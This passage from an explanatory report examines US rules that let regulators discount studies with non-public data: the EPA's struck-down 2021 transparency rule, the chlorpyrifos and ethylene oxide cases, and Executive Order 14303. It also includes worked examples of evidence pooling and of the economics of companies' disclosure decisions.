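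Health experts worried most about the Six Cities and American Cancer Society studies. The final rule let the EPA consider such studies at a lower weight even without an exemption. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *The Downfall of the "Secret Science" Rule* therefore overstates the rule's effect when it says such studies were assumed to be excluded unless the EPA chose to include them. Wheeler said the EPA would not automatically drop the Six Cities study, and he could have exempted it because of its age, privacy law, or the Health Effects Institute's earlier reanalysis of its data. But the program is right that the EPA would have had to put its reasons in writing, and opponents could have challenged them in court.

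Commenters objected to leaving exemptions to a political appointee, and some wanted a formal role for the agency's career scientists or its outside advisers. The EPA replied that the Administrator was the right person to decide. The Administrator could consider staff advice but did not have to follow it.

### The chlorpyrifos case

The EPA had already discounted a prominent study partly because it could not get the data, even though no general rule required it to do so. The study was about chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that farmers have used on many crops. Americans also used it at home until the EPA and the manufacturers agreed in 2000 to phase out most household uses.

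From the late 1990s, researchers at Columbia University recruited pregnant African American and Dominican women in northern Manhattan and the South Bronx. They measured chlorpyrifos in umbilical cord blood at birth and tested the children as they grew up. In 2011 Virginia Rauh and her colleagues reported results for 265 of the children at age seven. For each standard-deviation increase in exposure, IQ was on average 1.4% lower and working memory 2.8% lower. The researchers adjusted for other influences on the children's development, but an observational study cannot rule out all of them, and a single sample at birth measures exposure throughout pregnancy only roughly.

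The EPA asked Columbia for the raw data more than once, but Columbia withheld them, citing the participants' privacy. The agency still used the study in its 2016 risk assessment. It had previously set safe levels according to how strongly chlorpyrifos blocks cholinesterase, an enzyme that nerves need. Now it concluded that lower exposures could harm children's brains, and it based a much lower safe level on estimates of the Columbia mothers' exposure. By that measure, the residues on food were too high. Earlier that year, a panel of outside scientists had criticised the EPA's plan to calculate a limit directly from the study's cord-blood measurements, so access to the data was not the only concern.

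In 2017 Pruitt refused a petition to ban the use of chlorpyrifos on food. When the EPA rejected objections to that decision in 2019, it cited the missing data as one reason for not relying on the Columbia results. In 2020 it went back to basing its risk assessment on cholinesterase inhibition and described the science on brain development as unresolved.

Under federal food law, the EPA may allow a pesticide residue on food only if it finds a reasonable certainty of no harm. In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one that the EPA could not keep its existing limits for chlorpyrifos while treating the question of safety as unresolved. The court ordered the agency either to revoke the limits or to set ones it could find safe. The EPA revoked them all that August. In November 2023 another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, overturned the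 revocation because the EPA had not properly considered continuing to allow chlorpyrifos on some crops.

The chlorpyrifos case comes close to showing that setting aside a study over missing data can loosen regulation, since the EPA chose a much stricter safe level when it relied on the study than when it did not. But the scientific criticisms and the change of administration also affected the outcome, and it's hard to say how much the missing data mattered on their own. The burden of proof mattered a great deal in the Ninth Circuit because the law required a finding of safety. Unresolved doubts therefore counted against the pesticide, whereas in most rulemaking they count against the regulation.

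### The EPA's defence and the scientists' objections

When the EPA (2021) announced the final rule, Wheeler said, "No one should be afraid of being transparent, especially if individual privacy is protected." The agency argued that open data would improve later regulations by letting outside experts find errors and test other assumptions. It stressed that the rule excluded no study outright, did not require anyone to release private records, and applied equally to all studies, regardless of who funded them or what they found.

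The EPA also argued that it could not rely on scientific journals to make data available. It cited a study of 1,072 articles, which found that after journals adopted data-sharing policies, the share of articles with available data ranged from 0% to 83%, with a mean of 35%. In another study, researchers obtained the data and code for only 44% of 204 computational papers in *Science*. These figures show that voluntary sharing is patchy, but not how many of the EPA's own pivotal studies would have been given less weight under the rule. The agency gave no estimate of that, saying only that a regulation might depend on a handful of dose-response studies or on many, and that the extra administrative costs would be small. The Congressional Budget Office had earlier predicted that the EPA would use about half as many studies under a proposed bill, but that bill would have excluded studies altogether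 rather than giving them less weight, so the prediction is a poor guide to the rule's effect.

The proposal and the supplement together drew nearly a million public comments. In July 2018 the presidents of the three National Academies warned that the proposal threatened the credibility of regulatory science. In April 2020 the EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, expressed support for sharing data, which the agency highlighted. But the board also found that the EPA had offered "minimal justification" for thinking existing procedures inadequate, and said that the scientific method requires the use of all credible data.

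The second of these criticisms applies less to the final rule, which no longer excluded non-public studies outright, but the first still applies. The EPA cited general evidence that sharing data helps science, and said commenters had given examples of regulations based on incorrect data, but it did not show that errors in non-public studies had often led it to set the wrong limit.

Medical colleges and other science groups feared that the rule would undermine peer review, according to AAMC's *EPA Issues Final Rule on Scientific Research*. The EPA replied that peer reviewers do not usually reanalyse the underlying data. That is fair, and reviewers can miss problems, as they did with the retracted *Lancet* study of hydroxychloroquine. But the rule did not require anyone to reanalyse the data either. By default, it would give greater consideration to a study with open data that nobody had examined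 than to a closed study that other teams had replicated several times. The EPA could then use its nine factors to give the closed study more weight because of the replications.

The Emmett Environmental Law & Policy Clinic objected in its *Comments on Supplemental Notice in Docket ID No. EPA–HQ–OA–2018–0259* (2020) that the supplement unfairly treated academic and industry research differently. Other commenters expected the EPA to count manufacturers' pesticide tests as public because anyone could request them under the Freedom of Information Act. They pointed out that even expedited requests took a median of 493 days. In response, the EPA changed its definition so that data counted as public only if people could get them by the day it published its proposal.

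That change did not remove the imbalance. Pesticide law requires manufacturers to submit safety data to get a product approved, and they often claim the data as confidential business information. Because statutes overrode the rule wherever the two conflicted, the EPA could still approve a pesticide based on these tests. An academic study supporting a stricter regulation with confidential medical records would more often have depended on restricted access to its data or an exemption.

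### Why the court struck it down

The legal problem came from the EPA's choice of authority. In 2018 the EPA cited the Clean Air Act and seven other environmental laws, but for the final rule it relied only on its "housekeeping" authority to manage its own staff, business and records. That authority covers procedural rules, which organise an agency's internal work, but not substantive rules, which have binding legal force.

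Because it called the rule procedural, the EPA also put it into force at once, without the 30-day wait after publication that substantive rules normally require. President Biden took office two weeks later. An agency can postpone a rule during a lawsuit only if the rule has not yet taken effect, so the immediate start removed one quick way for the new administration to stop it.

The Environmental Defense Fund and two other groups sued. They argued that the EPA had no authority to issue the rule and that, even if it did, it could not make the rule effective immediately. They asked for a fast decision only on the second claim. To show that the rule harmed their members, they described scientists who used confidential data and had grant applications due that February. A former official of the National Institutes of Health said that research that the EPA would give little weight was unlikely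 to get funding.

On 27 January 2021, Judge Brian Morris of the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana ruled for the plaintiffs in *Environmental Defense Fund v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*. The main question for him was how much discretion the rule left the agency. Before the rule, EPA officials could give a study with closed data as much weight as any other. The rule required them to prefer studies with accessible data, and the Administrator could make exceptions only on five listed grounds and with written reasons. Morris concluded that the rule determined "outcomes rather than process". He also noted that it contained little procedure, since the EPA had yet to explain how staff would designate pivotal studies, document whether data were available, or ask for an exemption.

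He relied on two earlier D.C. Circuit decisions. One, from 2003, concerned an EPA press release announcing that the agency would stop considering certain human-subject studies submitted by outside parties. CropLife America, the pesticide makers' trade association, challenged the policy, and the court treated it as a binding change that went beyond internal procedure. The other concerned the Labor Department's method of calculating unemployment, which affected how the government distributed money. In both cases, an agency had set in advance how it would treat evidence that mattered to later decisions.

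Morris made the rule sound stricter than it was. At one point he wrote that, except in cases of technical infeasibility or privacy, the EPA could consider a study with closed data only if the Administrator exempted it. The regulation let the agency consider such studies and give them less weight. He also said the rule left no discretion, though officials would have had plenty in applying the nine factors. His main point doesn't depend on either statement, because officials still had to prefer accessible studies whether or not they thought the preference was scientifically justified.

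As a fallback, the EPA argued that it had "good cause" to skip the 30-day wait because the rule was crucial for confidence in its decisions. Courts generally accept this argument only when delay would do real harm to life, property or public safety. Morris found no such emergency and pointed out that the EPA had taken more than two and a half years to finish the rule.

The judge decided only that the rule could not take effect before 5 February, but his reasoning left it with almost no legal support. The EPA's lawyers had already conceded that the housekeeping power could not authorise the rule if it was substantive. The agency, now under the Biden administration, asked him to cancel the rule, and the plaintiffs did not object. He did so on 1 February in a two-page order, writing that the housekeeping power was "the only source of authority identified in the final rule", as quoted by Courthouse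 News Service. Biden's EPA Administrator, Michael Regan, signed the formal removal on 24 May, according to EPA's *Implementation of Vacatur*.

Morris did not decide whether giving less weight to non-public studies is good science, or whether the EPA could lawfully adopt the same standard under an environmental statute. He described peer review and other ways of validating confidential research only as background. The D.C. Circuit had held in 2002 that the EPA does not have to publish the data behind every study it uses, but that holding does not bar the EPA from preferring studies with public data. If the EPA tried again under the Clean Air Act, it would have to reconcile that preference with the Act's requirement that air quality criteria "accurately reflect the latest scientific knowledge". The next federal attempt came from the White House, in a 2025 executive order on scientific standards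 across the government.

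## What happens when officials apply a broad scientific standard case by case?

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. The order instructs federal agencies and covers every employee who produces, uses or communicates scientific information. It sets nine broad standards and lets senior officials in each agency decide when a piece of science falls short. It does not exclude studies with non-public data. Agencies have since cited the standards to support weakening a rule on a cancer-causing gas, closing a research office and ending a climate website. The agencies did not give non-public data as their reason in any of these three cases.

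### Nine tenets and a definition

The order defines "Gold Standard Science" by nine tenets. The science must be reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, collaborative and interdisciplinary, sceptical of its own findings and assumptions, and free of conflicts of interest. Its hypotheses must be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could prove them wrong. It must also undergo unbiased peer review and accept negative results as positive outcomes.

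These are ordinary aims for research, but they are harder to use as tests of a particular study because the order doesn't rank them or set a minimum standard for any of them. A study by one toxicologist isn't interdisciplinary, and nobody can quickly repeat a forty-year study of factory workers, but neither fact makes the results wrong.

The order also requires agencies to judge the "weight of scientific evidence". Officials must consider each relevant piece of information according to its quality and relevance, and combine it openly with the rest before reaching a conclusion. Their assessment must cover at least study design, fitness for purpose, replicability, peer review, and the transparency and reliability of the data. A hospital study with confidential data therefore remains admissible. An official may give it less weight because its data are closed, or more because other teams have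 replicated it, and the order does not limit either adjustment.

Guidance on the tenets followed in June 2025 from Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science office, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), according to the White House's *OSTP Issues Agency Guidance for Gold Standard Science* (2025). EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (January 2026) quotes the guidance tenet by tenet. It defines reproducibility as the ability of independent researchers to test a hypothesis through several methods and consistently get results that confirm or refute it, and replicability as getting the same result from the same study under the same conditions.

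Both definitions are stricter than the Information Quality Act guidelines, which a research team can meet on its own by sharing its data and code. The team cannot show that a finding is reproducible in the new sense until other researchers have tested the same hypothesis in other ways, which may take decades for a disease like cancer. This puts the first good study at a disadvantage, whether it finds that something is harmful or safe.

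The tenet on falsifiability raises a similar difficulty. The guidance suggests controlled experiments, randomised trials or advanced statistical tests. But the EPA acknowledges in its report that ethical, legal and financial constraints often prevent realistic experiments, and that randomised ones are sometimes impossible. Researchers may not assign people to breathe a suspected carcinogen, for example, so much of the evidence on pollution comes from observing people who were exposed anyway. Whether that evidence meets the tenet depends heavily on how strictly an official reads it.

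### What agencies must publish

The order requires agencies to publish the data and analyses behind any scientific information likely to substantially affect important policies or private decisions. They must also release the models they used to produce it, including the source code. Employees may not withhold a model under the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for internal deliberations unless the agency head first notifies OSTP and then agrees in writing. If agencies follow these provisions, outsiders will be able to rerun calculations they previously had to take on trust.

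The order's duty to publish has wide exceptions. It covers only information the agency possesses, and only as far as publication is practicable. Laws and policies that protect national security, personal information and confidential business information take precedence over it. The EPA never obtained Columbia's raw data on chlorpyrifos, so the order would not have obliged anyone to publish them. Harvard EELP's *Trump Signed Executive Order Directing Agencies to Revoke and Revise Agencies' Scientific Integrity Policies* (2025) overstates the provision by describing a requirement that all models and analyses be publicly available.

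The EPA's 2018 proposal was a written exclusion rule, and its clauses make a useful comparison.

| | EPA's 2018 proposal | Executive Order 14303 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | Dose-response data and models behind significant regulations | All scientific information that agencies produce or use |
| Studies with non-public data | Excluded, unless exempt | Admissible, with the transparency of the data as one factor in their weight |
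| Cautious assumptions | EPA to reconsider, case by case, its default that harm rises in a straight line from zero | No reliance on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions, unless the law requires them or they are "otherwise pertinent" |
| Past work | Undecided | Agencies to review their actions from January 2021 to January 2025 |
| Exemptions | EPA Administrator, where publication is not feasible | White House budget director, for "good cause" |
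| National security | No general exemption | Applies only if the agency head decides that it should |
| Route to court | Opponents could sue over the final rule | The order creates no enforceable rights, so opponents must usually challenge a later agency action |

An exclusion rule is blunt, but researchers can read it and work out whether their study will count. Under the order, two officials could treat the same study differently and both cite the nine tenets. The order is also harder to challenge directly in court. A judge in Montana could examine the EPA's 2021 rule because it specified in writing which studies officials should prefer. People who object to how an agency applies the order generally have to wait until the agency issues or repeals a regulation, then argue that it acted arbitrarily in that case.

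Agencies must review past work only from the four years of the Biden administration. A general concern about scientific quality would not explain why they can skip their decisions from 2017 to 2020. The national-security clause gives agency heads similar discretion, and could cover government tests of AI models.

### Who decides

Each agency head must put a senior official in charge of alleged violations, either a presidential appointee or someone else from outside the career civil service. This official can have scientific information corrected and can refer employees for discipline if they also broke the agency's own policies. The official may consult scientists when setting up the process but doesn't have to. Unless another law applies, this process is the "sole and exclusive" way to resolve such complaints.

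The order also revived the scientific integrity policies that agencies had in January 2021, so the EPA replaced its January 2025 policy with the 2012 version, according to Harvard EELP. Barbati-Dajches, a critic quoted by AIP, pointed out that agencies had created integrity policies mainly to keep political influence out of science, and that the guidance did not emphasize this purpose. Kratsios has answered that directing publicly funded research is "the responsibility of those appointed to represent the people".

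His argument is sound for questions of value, such as how much cancer risk a community should have to accept, because voters have a claim to decide those through the people they elect. It is much weaker for scientific questions, such as whether a study measured exposure properly. The order exempts the non-scientific parts of agency decisions, so the appointee's power applies mainly to the scientific questions.

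### The supporters' case

*Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, gives the main arguments in favour of the order. CEI senior fellow Marlo Lewis says that because federal rules substantially affect Americans' lives, the public, including leading scientists, should be able to assess how agencies use science. He also welcomes the order's stance against unrealistic models and selective reporting of results.

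The SCORE researchers could replicate only about half of the social and behavioural papers they tested. That is weak evidence of how often toxicologists are wrong, but it is a good reason to be wary of relying on any single unrepeated study.

The order gives three examples of misused science. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) let a teachers' union edit its advice on reopening schools during the pandemic. The National Marine Fisheries Service based an opinion that threatened Maine's lobster fishery on a worst-case projection for right whales, even though it believed the projection was "very likely" wrong. And several agencies used a climate scenario that assumes the world will burn more coal than it can probably recover.

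Two of the three complaints are about agencies' assumptions, and the third is about outside influence on a document. All three deserve an answer, but none involves a study with secret data. In the whale case, the D.C. Circuit overturned the agency's opinion under existing law, without any new scientific standard. The strongest argument for the order is therefore its requirement that officials state how likely their scenarios are, which would improve a regulation whether it made it stricter or looser.

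### What the EPA says it has done

The EPA's January 2026 report mostly describes what the agency was already doing. It cites a peer review policy from 2006, the revived 2012 integrity policy, and a secure data enclave that provides access to selected data without publishing them in full. AIP found that agencies' plans generally built on existing efforts.

The EPA's second *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* report (2026) covers August 2025 to January 2026 and lists eleven newer activities. They include renewing the charters of three advisory committees, a pilot project that uses satellites to track cover crops, and an early plan for assessing fluoride that the agency says meets all nine tenets. None involves rejecting or discounting a study because its data were not public. The agency had not yet developed measures of whether the programme was working and was still preparing basic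 staff training.

In September 2025 the EPA proposed changing how it evaluates the risks of chemicals already on the market and writing the order's definition of "weight of scientific evidence" into the regulation. Staff would then have to consider the transparency of a study's data in every such evaluation. Manufacturers could also sue the EPA for ignoring it, which they cannot do under the order alone.

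The same proposal would let the EPA choose which uses of a chemical and which routes of exposure to examine. The agency would judge each use separately and could account for protective equipment when estimating workers' exposure. These changes could make it harder to find that a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, but they have little to do with the quality of studies. The EPA still lists the whole proposal under the tenets of reproducibility, transparency and unbiased peer review.

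### Ethylene oxide

The fullest test so far concerns ethylene oxide, a cancer-causing gas that companies use to sterilise about 20 billion medical devices a year in the United States, half of the total. In 2016 the EPA's programme for assessing toxic substances published a new estimate of the gas's cancer risk, about 60 times the value the agency had used ten years earlier. In 2024 the EPA used the new estimate to set stricter limits for sterilising plants, which it expected to cut their emissions by 90%. In March 2026 the agency proposed to repeal several of the 2024 standards, including all those based on the new estimate (Vargas 2026, *EPA Proposed Rescinding Ethylene Oxide Emissions Standards for Commercial Sterilizers*). The EPA (2026) said the proposal would ensure "consistency with the law and gold standard science".

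The first of the EPA's two grounds is legal. The agency now reads the Clean Air Act as allowing only one review of the health risks from each industry, and it completed that review for sterilisers in 2006. If the courts accept this reading, the EPA could not do a second review for any industry, however good the new evidence was.

The second ground is that the 2016 estimate is too uncertain. The EPA derived it by fitting a dose-response curve to cancers among more than 18,000 workers in a federal study. Several curves fitted well. In the Federal Register (2026), the agency cites its own 2019 calculation that another reasonable curve could have reduced the estimate to as little as half. Using the central estimate instead of a cautious upper limit could have reduced it to as little as a third. Together, the two choices could have reduced it to as little as a fifth.

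A fivefold reduction would still leave the estimate about 12 times higher than the one from 2006. Earthjustice's *Comments of Public Health and Environmental Organizations* (2026), which opposes the repeal, cites the EPA's 2024 figures, which put the lifetime cancer risk from plants' actual emissions at 5,000 in a million for the most exposed people if there were no risk-based limits. Dividing that by five gives 1,000 in a million, ten times the maximum the agency normally considers acceptable. The uncertainty that the EPA has measured is therefore too small to remove its reason for the limits.

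In 2020 the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality put the risk about 2,000 times lower than the EPA did. Bogen, Bus and colleagues (2024) attribute most of the gap to the choice of curve, since both agencies used the same federal study of workers. Publishing more data would not settle this dispute, because it is about analysis. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit upheld both the EPA's estimate and the EPA's rejection of the Texas one. The Intercept (2021) cited evidence that industry groups had funded and led the Texas assessment. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, denied that an email about the assessment showed an offer to draft it. The EPA mentions the Texas figure in its proposal but does not adopt it.

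The agency also argues that new evidence has emerged since the court's decision. It cites two studies from 2025, giving their titles in footnotes but not describing their results. *Exposure to ethylene oxide and relative rates of female breast cancer mortality* (Kelly-Reif, Bertke and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason for concern. It followed 7,549 women from the same group of workers until the end of 2021, by which time 181 had died of breast cancer. Women with the equivalent of ten years' exposure at the legal workplace limit died of breast cancer at about three times the rate of unexposed women (ratio 3.15, 95% confidence interval 1.78 to 5.60). Two of the four researchers, including the lead author, work for the federal institute for workplace safety. A third has given expert opinions for people suing over ethylene oxide.

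The other study, by Ciriaco Valdez-Flores and three colleagues, examined a different group of workers, from ethylene oxide manufacturing. Three of its authors also contributed to *Comments on the Draft Cancer Inhalation Unit Risk (IUR) Factor* (Li, Bus and colleagues, 2026), a response to California's draft risk estimate. That response lists one of the three as an employee of the consulting firm Exponent and the other two as independent consultants. In *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising "Gold Standard" Suppression of Science*, Gehrke and Pacenza (2026) write that industry consultants produced the handful of newer studies that suggest the gas is less toxic. They name the funders as the American Chemistry Council, the company Vantage Specialty Chemicals and the Center for Truth in Science, and they call the Center's own funding opaque. They do not match funders to studies, so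 their article does not establish who paid for the Valdez-Flores study.

Industry funding is a reason to examine a study closely, but not to discard it. Still, freedom from conflicts of interest is one of the nine tenets, and the EPA cited the two studies as grounds for doubt without discussing the funding or conflicts of either. Its fact sheet (EPA, 2026) refers only to "new epidemiological studies" and better statistical methods, under the heading "Trump EPA's Commitment to Gold Standard Science". The agency has asked for comments on whether the 2016 estimate is still suitable and has promised to answer all significant ones, so it will have to address the criticism if it finalises the repeal. The reasoning in its proposal would justify reopening almost any risk estimate, since the EPA admits that it is "not entirely clear" how many new studies there are but considers it "plausible that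 any new information could change" its view.

Supporters of the repeal have serious arguments. The EPA says that many devices cannot be sterilised safely and effectively any other way, and that plants might have to close. ACSH's *The Ethylene Oxide Dilemma* points out that most studies of people have found no link with cancer, and that the human body produces some of the gas itself. The expected increase in cancers is also small, from about 0.1 cases a year to 0.4 if the risk-based limits are dropped, according to the EPA's 2024 figures. The agency expects the whole proposal to save companies about $43 million a year. But the danger would fall mainly on people who live near the plants, and about 3,900 of them would face a risk above the EPA's usual maximum. Earthjustice expects more harm than these figures suggest, because the agency also wants to relax its requirements for monitoring and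 for containing leaks.

The Federal Register notice contains no such comparison. The EPA estimated that the proposal would add 7.8 tons of emissions a year but said it could not estimate the effect on health because of limits in its data and methods. However, it had published such estimates two years earlier.

The agency could have made both arguments without the executive order. Its objection to using an upper limit resembles the order's clause on "overly precautionary" assumptions, but the agency had already raised the same uncertainty in 2019. In the ethylene oxide case, the label gave the decision more authority, but the decision rested on other grounds.

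### The label on its own

Elsewhere, agencies have used the label with less explanation. In June 2025 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration closed climate.gov, its main website for explaining climate science, and sent visitors to another page. A banner described the change as "in compliance with Executive Order 14303", although that order requires transparency and the change made information harder to find. According to Gehrke and Pacenza, who work for a group that monitors government websites, the administration never said which tenet of the order the site had violated.

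The same article reports that in February 2026 the EPA dissolved its main research office. The replacement has about 1,200 fewer employees and sits within the Administrator's office. A spokesperson said the decision was "based on gold-standard science", and the EPA's second report lists the new office first among its activities under the order. The Department of Energy also cited gold standard science when it merged its specialist advisory committees into one, cutting total membership from around 150 to 22. No scientific standard requires these changes, whether or not they are good ways to organise research.

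Gehrke and Pacenza accuse the EPA of applying the standard selectively to formaldehyde, another cancer-causing chemical. They say the agency used the peer review record of its existing assessment to argue for a new risk calculation, then said its own draft of that calculation did not need peer review. If they are right, the EPA exempted its preferred result from peer review, one of the standard's nine tenets.

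They also criticise the CDC for changing its web page on autism in November 2025. The page now describes the statement that vaccines do not cause autism as "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies have not ruled out the possibility. Decades of research have found no link between vaccines and autism, and no study can rule out every possible effect. The passages they quote do not mention the executive order, so this is at most an example of the same kind of reasoning. But it shows that a demand for certainty can undermine a well-supported finding of safety as easily as a finding of harm.

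Gehrke and Pacenza warn that a rule the White House budget office proposed in 2026 would go further by letting political appointees reject science that does not fit the administration's priorities. The office took comments on it until 13 July. This is how opponents describe the proposal, and the final text may differ. If the rule did allow this, appointees could reject a study without finding fault with it under any of the nine tenets.

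## What does excluding non-public evidence do to risk estimates and to the incentives of those who hold it?

When officials exclude or discount studies with non-public data, the risk estimate can change enough to reverse a decision. The rule also affects what people do with their evidence, because a company that knows the regulator will ignore non-public data can take that into account when it decides what to test and publish.

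### Five invented studies

In this invented example, five studies estimate how much a career's exposure to a solvent raises factory workers' risk of kidney disease. Two large studies used confidential medical records, and each estimated an extra risk of 0.06, or six more cases for every 100 workers. Three small studies published all their data, and each estimated an extra risk of 0.02. The standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to have shifted an estimate, is 0.01 for each large study and 0.02 for each small one.

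A common way to combine such results is inverse-variance pooling, which weights each study by one divided by the square of its standard error. Each large study gets a weight of 10,000 and each small one 2,500. The pooled estimate is the weighted average:

(2 × 10,000 × 0.06 + 3 × 2,500 × 0.02) ÷ 27,500 = 0.049

Its standard error is one divided by the square root of the total weight, or 0.006. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side.

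| Studies used | Pooled estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All five at full weight | 0.049 | 0.037 to 0.061 |
| All five, with the confidential two at quarter weight | 0.036 | 0.018 to 0.054 |
| The three public ones | 0.020 | −0.003 to 0.043 |

All five studies together give clear evidence of harm. Giving the large studies a quarter of their normal weight counts each as if it were no more precise than a small one, which lowers the estimate by about a quarter. The quarter weight is only an illustration, since the EPA's 2021 rule set no figure. If the regulator can use only the three public studies, the estimate falls by more than half and the interval includes zero. An official could then truthfully say that the public studies show no statistically significant effect. Many people would take that to mean the solvent is safe, although the same studies are compatible with four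 extra cases per 100 workers.

The calculation assumes that the studies are independent and unbiased, that their standard errors are right, and that all five measure the same effect. The last assumption looks doubtful, because the gap between the two groups is about three times its standard error, and chance would produce one that large only about three times in 1,000. A careful analyst would look for a reason, such as heavier exposure in the factories that the large studies covered. Random-effects pooling, which lets the true effect differ between studies, gives a less precise estimate of 0.042, with an interval of 0.023 to 0.061 that still excludes zero.

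Excluding the confidential studies would improve the estimate if they shared a serious flaw. Suppose both overstate the risk by the same amount. Excluding them removes that error but also most of the data. If we judge an estimate by its average squared distance from the truth, giving the confidential studies full weight is best when the overstatement is below about 0.007, quarter weight is best between 0.007 and 0.022, and exclusion is best above that. Supporters of exclusion therefore need only show that the studies overstate the risk by a little more than a third of the reported effect. But a hospital's refusal to publish its records is not evidence of such an error.

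Exclusion can also make a product look more dangerous. If the large confidential studies had found 0.02 and the small public ones 0.06, the pooled estimate would be 0.031, and a public-data rule would nearly double it, to 0.06. The rule favors deregulation only when the studies it removes report more harm than the ones it keeps.

### How much certainty to demand

Whether the lower estimate changes the decision depends on how sure the regulator needs to be. In a simple model, the regulator can err by restricting a product needlessly, with a loss of C, or by failing to restrict a harmful one, with a loss of H. H is the harm that regulation would have prevented, minus the cost of regulating. Let p be the probability that the product is harmful enough to be worth restricting.

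Restricting it is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of that mistake is (1 − p) × C. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × H. Restriction is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

p > C ÷ (C + H)

If needless regulation would cost $100 million and missed harm $900 million, the regulator should act once the probability of harm exceeds 10%. If the costs are equal, the threshold is 50%. Anyone who demands 95% certainty before regulating is treating needless regulation as 19 times worse than missed harm. That could be right when the regulation would ban the only treatment for a fatal disease because it is suspected of causing a rash, but it is harder to defend for a solvent that has substitutes.

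Researchers use a 95% confidence interval to limit how often they mistake chance for a real effect. The interval doesn't reflect the consequences of that mistake or of missing a real effect. For someone who knows nothing else about the solvent, the three public studies imply a probability of about 96% that it adds some risk, even though their 95% interval includes zero.

A regulator also needs to know whether the risk is large enough to justify restricting the solvent. Suppose the extra risk must exceed 0.03. For someone with no other information, the probability that it does is 99.9% using all five studies, 75% if the confidential ones are given quarter weight, and 19% using only the public ones.

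| Costs of the two mistakes | Probability needed | All five studies | Confidential two at quarter weight | Public three only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed harm is 9 times worse | 10% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| Equal | 50% | Restrict | Restrict | Don't restrict |
| Needless regulation is 19 times worse | 95% | Restrict | Don't restrict | Don't restrict |

Excluding the confidential studies makes no difference to a regulator whose threshold for acting is 10%. If the threshold is 95%, just giving those studies less weight is enough to block the restriction. A rule that only discounts confidential evidence can therefore have the same effect as excluding it when the regulator must also meet a high threshold for acting.

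In practice, a regulator can often wait for more research or choose a milder restriction, and waiting may be best if the answer will come soon and the harm is reversible. People also disagree about C and H, partly because those who would pay for a regulation are often not the ones at risk. Sometimes the legislature has already chosen a low threshold, as when US food law requires a "reasonable certainty of no harm" from pesticide residues.

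### What a company's silence reveals

The estimates above treat the set of available studies as fixed. But companies choose which of their results to release, and that choice depends on what the regulator will conclude if they say nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1981. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) gives the example of a salesman with a chart showing that one furnace costs less over its lifetime. A sensible customer will wonder about the figures the chart leaves out.

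Suppose ten companies each make a different chemical and have tested it accurately. One company found 1 case of disease per 1,000 workers, another found 2, and so on up to 10. The regulator knows this range but not which company has which result. The more harm it expects from a chemical, the stricter the limits it will set, so every company wants its chemical to look safe. Companies may keep their results secret but cannot falsify them.

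If nobody publishes, the regulator assumes the average, 5.5, for every company. The companies with results of 1 to 5 would be better off publishing, so they do. The regulator can now work out that the silent companies have 6 to 10, which averages 8, so the companies with 6 and 7 publish too. The average for the rest rises to 9, so the company with 8 publishes, and then so does the company with 9. The last company may stay silent, but the regulator knows its result is 10.

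Economists call this process unravelling. It depends on adverse inference, which means treating a refusal to disclose as a sign that the withheld evidence is unfavourable. A regulator that does not draw this inference gets less evidence.

| What the regulator assumes about silent companies | Who publishes | True average of the silent companies |
|---|---|---|
| No harm, because there is no evidence of any | Nobody | 5.5 |
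| Average harm (5.5) | Companies with 1 to 5 | 8 |
| The average for companies that would choose silence | Companies with 1 to 9 | 10 |

If a regulator can't act without evidence of harm, a strict public-data rule gives companies no reason to publish their results. The regulator must treat an unpublished result as no result, so even the company with the safest chemical would look worse reporting one case per 1,000 than reporting nothing. Companies also have little reason to test chemicals they suspect are dangerous.

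### When the disclosure argument fails

Unravelling requires several conditions that often don't hold in regulation. One is that companies can't falsify results. *Equal Treatment for Regulatory Science* (Wagner and Michaels, 2004) describes falsification by US coal mine operators, who had to sample the dust their miners breathed and send the samples to a government laboratory. They could be fined if there was too much dust. In the 1990s the laboratory discovered that operators had tampered with hundreds of samples. The suspicious samples came from about a third of the mines that the law covered, and courts convicted more than 200 operators and contractors.

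The regulator also has to know that the evidence exists. Suppose ten more companies have never tested their chemicals, whose true levels of harm also run from 1 to 10. The regulator can't tell these companies from the ones that are hiding results, so it estimates a silent company's level of harm at about 6.4 instead of 10. Companies with results of 7 to 10 therefore look safer if they stay silent. The regulator is more likely to know what evidence exists where the law requires specific tests. With many AI companies, outsiders may not know what a developer has tested unless it has a duty to tell them.

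Disclosure may also hurt a company, for instance by revealing a formula to competitors. If publishing hurts slightly more than one extra case per 1,000 would, then the companies with 8, 9 and 10 cases per 1,000 all stay silent. A company may even hide good news if the regulator could use it to demand more. For example, data showing that a factory can cut its emissions cheaply might lead to a tighter limit. Some regulators also aren't free to infer harm from a company's silence. An agency that has to prove harm would struggle to defend a regulation in court by pointing to what a company had not published.

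Finally, the inference makes sense only if the holder of the evidence has a reason to hide bad results. The Harvard researchers who withheld the Six Cities data had promised their participants confidentiality whatever the records showed about soot, so their refusal was not evidence that the risk was high or low. Excluding their study could not have led them to release the records, because the promise would still have applied.

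Academic researchers are more likely to respond to such a rule by avoiding confidential data, which in health research often means doing smaller studies. A company with an unfavourable study, however, has an incentive to withhold the data, because that keeps the study from counting. Under the EPA's 2018 proposal, withholding the data would have excluded even a study the agency already knew about, unless the Administrator granted an exemption.

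### Do public-data rules bind companies?

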